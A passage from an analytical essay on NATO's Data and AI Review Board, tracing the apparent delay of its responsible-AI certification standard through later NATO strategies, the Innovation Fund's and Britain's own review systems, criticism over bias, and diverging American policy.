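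The toolkit is also voluntary because the Allies control their own forces. Few governments would let a NATO board examine their weapons software or forbid its use, and those with the most advanced systems would probably be the least willing. Allies may also come to understand responsible AI differently, as the American strategy of January 2026 shows. The toolkit at least gives them a common starting point.

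This argument does not apply to the Enterprise. NATO could have given the board, or some other office, the power to check projects in NATO's own agencies without giving it authority over any national army. The difficulty of finding one threshold for many uses is a good argument against a uniform performance standard, but outside checks do not require one. A reviewer from another agency could ask to see the vehicle detector's test results in snow and check whether analysts had received a warning. To limit the delay, NATO could reserve such reviews for tools whose errors might lead to deaths.

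## The first meeting and what the board has delivered since

The DARB met for the first time on 7 February 2023, almost four months after ministers agreed to create it. The only agenda item NATO made public was the certification standard, which the board began to develop that day and was due to complete by the end of the year. As of December 2026, NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard, a toolkit or a second meeting. The board may have completed the standard and toolkit and met again in private, but later documents give only partial clues.

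### A standard due by the end of 2023

In its announcement, NATO said the standard would turn the Principles of Responsible Use into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. It did not explain why it singled out these three. They may be the easiest to check, since a reviewer can see whether an off switch works, whether a team kept records and whether it ran tests. It is harder to write a checklist that settles whether a use is lawful or how much bias is tolerable.

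The schedule of less than 11 months was tight because the board needed a single document that would suit projects as different as cyber defence and climate analysis. The board was still setting up its subgroups in April, according to the British advisory panel's minutes.

NATO had announced only that work on a standard had begun, though some press reports said it had "launched" one. The day after the meeting, NATO Allied Command Transformation, which leads the alliance's military modernisation, posted the same text under an accurate headline, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

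The deadline seems to have passed without an announcement. The NATO Library's list of NATO news about AI includes the start of work on the standard. The next two entries, which take the list to 31 January 2024, cover events around a security conference in Munich and the future of military medicine. The list may be incomplete, but a finished standard would have been an obvious item to include.

The British minutes also suggest that the board missed its deadline. The American toolkit that was informing the board's work in January 2024 had come out only two months earlier, so if the board had finished on time, it would have had a few weeks to use the toolkit. The board was probably still drafting in January, though it could have been working on a different product by then.

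### The staff briefing and Loutas's remarks

In May 2024 Nguyen presented a timeline of NATO's milestones in new technologies, which lists the board's creation under 2022. Under 2023, when the standard was due, it lists an implementation plan for data exploitation, a strategy for carrying out the digital transformation and the quantum strategy, but not the standard. The timeline consists mostly of strategies and plans, so a technical document might not have qualified.

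On another slide Nguyen listed standards, assessments and toolkits among the board's aims, but did not name a finished example. Nguyen also said that one of NATO's main challenges with AI was that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards. The remark was about AI in general, but it applies well to a standard that had still not been announced five months after it was due.

Nikos Loutas, then Nguyen's colleague at headquarters, spoke about the board at an AI summit in London, probably in June 2024. He said NATO had set it up to ensure that the principles were not just theoretical. The short news report carried by the Philippine News Agency does not mention a standard or a toolkit, but Loutas may have said more. Lord Aamer Sarfraz, a member of the British parliament, suggested at the time that third parties should check the data behind AI systems, much as auditors check a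 company's accounts. He worried about biased developers and about adversaries who might manipulate the data.

### The Revised AI Strategy of July 2024

NATO issued its Revised AI Strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024, again publishing only a summary. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the summary contained few details and that NATO seemed optimistic about generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. NATO called it "vital" to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also warned at some length about disinformation.

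Two of the strategy's nine desired outcomes concern work that ministers had assigned to the board, although the summary does not name the board. In one, NATO sought "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for adopting AI responsibly. The word "growing" may mean that some of these tools already existed, or it may only express an ambition.

The other outcome is an Alliance-wide testing system. NATO wanted to be able to determine whether people can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles, by testing it under a range of technical and operational conditions at centres affiliated with the accelerator DIANA. Breaking Defense pointed out that NATO had said in 2021 only that national test centres "could" support its AI plans, but said in 2024 that the new system "will" use DIANA's network. Such tests would produce evidence from outside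 the project team, unlike the board's self-assessments.

In a passage on certification, NATO said it needed to understand better what testers, AI safety bodies and certification services were available, so that it could develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certifying AI. It is odd that NATO still needed this seven months after completing a certification standard. The two can be reconciled, because the passage is about certifying the technology itself, while the board was writing a process standard about how teams work. Still, the passage reads more like the early stage of a project than the next step after a finished one.

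The strategy also shows why the board's task had become harder. The principle of reliability depends on a well-defined use, but NATO acknowledged in 2024 that the newest models serve many purposes. A headquarters might install a chatbot to summarise reports and find that its staff also use it to translate messages, write code and draft orders. The project team could test each use separately, or restrict the chatbot to the uses it has tested. Either way, the team would need guidance that the board might not have thought to write when it started work in February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT.

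NATO also mentioned the technical and governance difficulties of using civilian products for military purposes. A team that buys a commercial model may not know what data the company trained it on, and then cannot answer basic questions about traceability or bias. The standard would have to specify what evidence the team can accept instead. These difficulties could explain a delay, but NATO has not given a reason for one.

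### Data quality and the push for speed

NATO has a Data Quality Framework, a common method for managing the quality of data across its own bodies and among Allies, and approved a public version of it on 6 August 2025 (NATO, 2025). The framework includes measurable indicators for each of seven dimensions of quality: accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness, validity and granularity (level of detail). It also includes guidance on automatic checks and on tracking data lineage, which is where data came from and what people have done to it since.

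NATO said the framework aligns data management with the Principles of Responsible Use, so that AI models work with reliable inputs. The announcement did not mention the DARB, but the board's standard was also meant to cover data exploitation, so the two documents overlap. NATO now has a published method for data that includes things to measure, while less detail about the board's standard is public.

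However, the framework could not replace that standard. In the invented example of the vehicle detector, the archive's images might be accurate, up to date and correctly labelled, but very few might show snow. A completeness check would catch this only if someone had already decided that the archive should cover winter. That decision depends on how people will use the model, which is the kind of question the board's standard is supposed to raise.

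In January 2026 NATO set out the Alliance Digital Strategy, which looks ahead to 2035. The strategy promotes wider use of AI "with consideration for" the principles. This includes running AI at the "tactical edge", close to the fighting, where it could support quick decisions and let units operate more autonomously.

The strategy also lists some of the measures NATO will use to judge its progress, including the share of missions that use cloud services, the gains in effectiveness from AI and automated decision aids, how well systems work together, and whether designers build in security and privacy. None of them tracks compliance with the Principles of Responsible Use. The certification rates on the list refer to staff training. If NATO's agencies were already applying a certification standard for AI, the share of projects that met it would be an obvious figure to track. NATO has not dropped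 the subject, since it wants staff training to cover responsible use and plans to add more measures.

The emphasis on speed is stronger still in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed at The Hague in 2025. Under the plan, Allies aim to bring new technological products into their armed forces within 24 months at most. NATO says the plan will help them accept risk and test technologies, partly by creating "NATO standards of approval that build trust". It is unclear from NATO's short description whether these standards will cover responsible use or only whether a product works and fits with other equipment. If they cover responsible use, companies might care more about them than about the board's standard, because approval would lead directly to sales.

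NATO describes the plan on its topic page of 30 November 2026, which still lists the DARB. Two sentences on the page cover the board's role and membership. Neither those sentences nor the page's account of AI policy mentions a certification standard.

### Who uses the board's work?

There is little public evidence that any Ally or NATO body uses anything the board has produced. The NATO Innovation Fund and the British defence ministry, which might be expected to do so, have described their own arrangements in some detail.

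The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) describes the board in nearly the same words as the founding summary, but the fund developed its own framework to check start-ups against NATO's principles. The framework covers how well a company fits the fund's strategy, how much the technology matters to defence, how the company's leaders behave, what harm could result, and whether the company and its technology follow the principles. The fund repeats the review every year and works out an action plan with each company.

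The NATO Innovation Fund has good reasons to want a separate framework. It also invests in fields such as biotechnology, and it has to judge a whole company, including its finances, rather than a single AI project. The separate framework therefore does not prove that the board had nothing to offer. But NATO had meant the board's standard to help companies too, and an AI start-up looking for investment is a strong case for using it. The fund instead wrote that NATO "is building relevant frameworks" for several technologies, more than three years after the board first met.

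Britain has contributed to the board, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the country's own system, which is built on five national principles and a 2024 policy known as JSP 936. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the body that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer submits a yearly statement on how the organisation follows the policy, with auditable evidence, but doesn't certify individual systems. The ministry calls its work on responsible AI "formative" and admits to gaps in skills and data management.

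The UK Ministry of Defence says its central guidance draws on "allied expertise", which could include the board's. But it doesn't need to adopt a NATO toolkit to follow NATO's principles, because the reliability principle allows for NATO or national certification procedures. An Ally with a developed system of its own may be the least likely to use the board's products. Smaller Allies, which would otherwise have to write a policy from scratch, have more to gain from them.

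### Criticism over bias, and NATO's habit of secrecy

In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 article for the NATO Association of Canada, Tessa McDermid credits the board with laying groundwork but argues that NATO still lacks an "overarching standard" for monitoring whether bias mitigation works. DIANA's choice of companies for its 2026 programme prompted the article. Several of them make military AI, such as decision aids and autonomous drones, and McDermid is concerned that they are developing their products before NATO has rules for measuring bias in them.

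The article concentrates on gender. A recruiting algorithm trained on old personnel records may pass over women because few served in the past. A voice system may fail to recognise a female soldier. A targeting system may also harm men by mistaking male civilians for combatants. McDermid's proposed remedies include representative training data, records of how the data was collected and what it is suitable for, and more women and gender scholars among the developers.

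McDermid is right that NATO has not published such a standard, and in its February 2023 announcement the board did not list bias mitigation among the principles it would stress. Even finishing the certification standard might not resolve McDermid's criticism. A process standard can require a team to look for bias and record what it did, but McDermid wants to know whether the measures succeed. To judge that, someone must decide what to measure and how large a difference is acceptable.

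McDermid also reports one attempt to fill the gap, a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization. It proposes a systematic way to assess AI systems against the six principles by adapting an existing model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. According to McDermid, measurement problems remain, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. The paper does not seem easy to find publicly, and as a research proposal, it does not bind NATO's agencies.

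NATO may, however, have a standard that it has not published. After remarking that NATO is not known for publishing a lot, Van Weel added, "We try to keep secrets a lot." He was speaking in December 2021 about the AI Strategy, ten months before ministers created the board, but the habit he described is real. NATO could have sent a standard to its agencies and their contractors without putting it online. It would also have good reason to keep some self-assessments secret, since a list of an intelligence tool's weaknesses would be useful to an enemy.

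The reply works less well for the standard itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Van Weel made his remark while explaining why NATO had made an exception and published its plans, partly to "bridge a gap of distrust" in the technology. The board's first aim is also to build trust. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study that draws on interviews with senior officials, presents the principles as a way to convince private firms that NATO is ethical and trustworthy, after it had struggled to establish its credibility with them. A standard can do little to reassure companies or the public if they cannot read it. NATO has released public versions of its data strategy and Data Quality Framework, so it could presumably have done the same for the standard.

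### What a change in American policy could mean for the board

The International Centre for Defence and Security argued in November 2026 that Washington has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI Strategy. It cited the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI. Its researchers see a cultural gap between the United States, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who care more about adopting AI safely, openly and with someone accountable for it.

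This contrast is slightly overstated, since European governments also endorsed NATO's 24-month target, and ministers from every Ally told the board in 2022 not to delay adoption unnecessarily. But even a moderate difference could matter because each country has a nominee on the board. If the American nominee is an official, he or she would presumably follow the new policy and might oppose a standard that requires much evidence or restricts how forces use a model. If the board decides by consensus, as NATO's committees do, the other members would then have to weaken the standard or go without one.

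The United States might also allow a demanding standard, because its own forces would not have to use it. The disagreement would then move to procurement, since NATO's agencies would have to follow the standard but would probably want to buy some American software. A supplier used to the Pentagon's terms might be unwilling to produce extra documents for a much smaller customer, and the agency would have to choose between the product and the standard.

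There is some room for agreement, because many of the questions about testing, data and monitoring in the Pentagon's toolkit would be useful even to a commander with no interest in ethics. The board could build on those questions and leave the more contested ones to national policy, though the resulting standard would cover less than the six principles suggest.

The International Centre for Defence and Security wants European Allies to be able to use military AI without American help, and to introduce it coherently and safely. To do this, they would need shared methods of checking one another's systems. They all already have a seat on the DARB, and since its toolkits are voluntary, a group of European countries could adopt one together without waiting for the United States.
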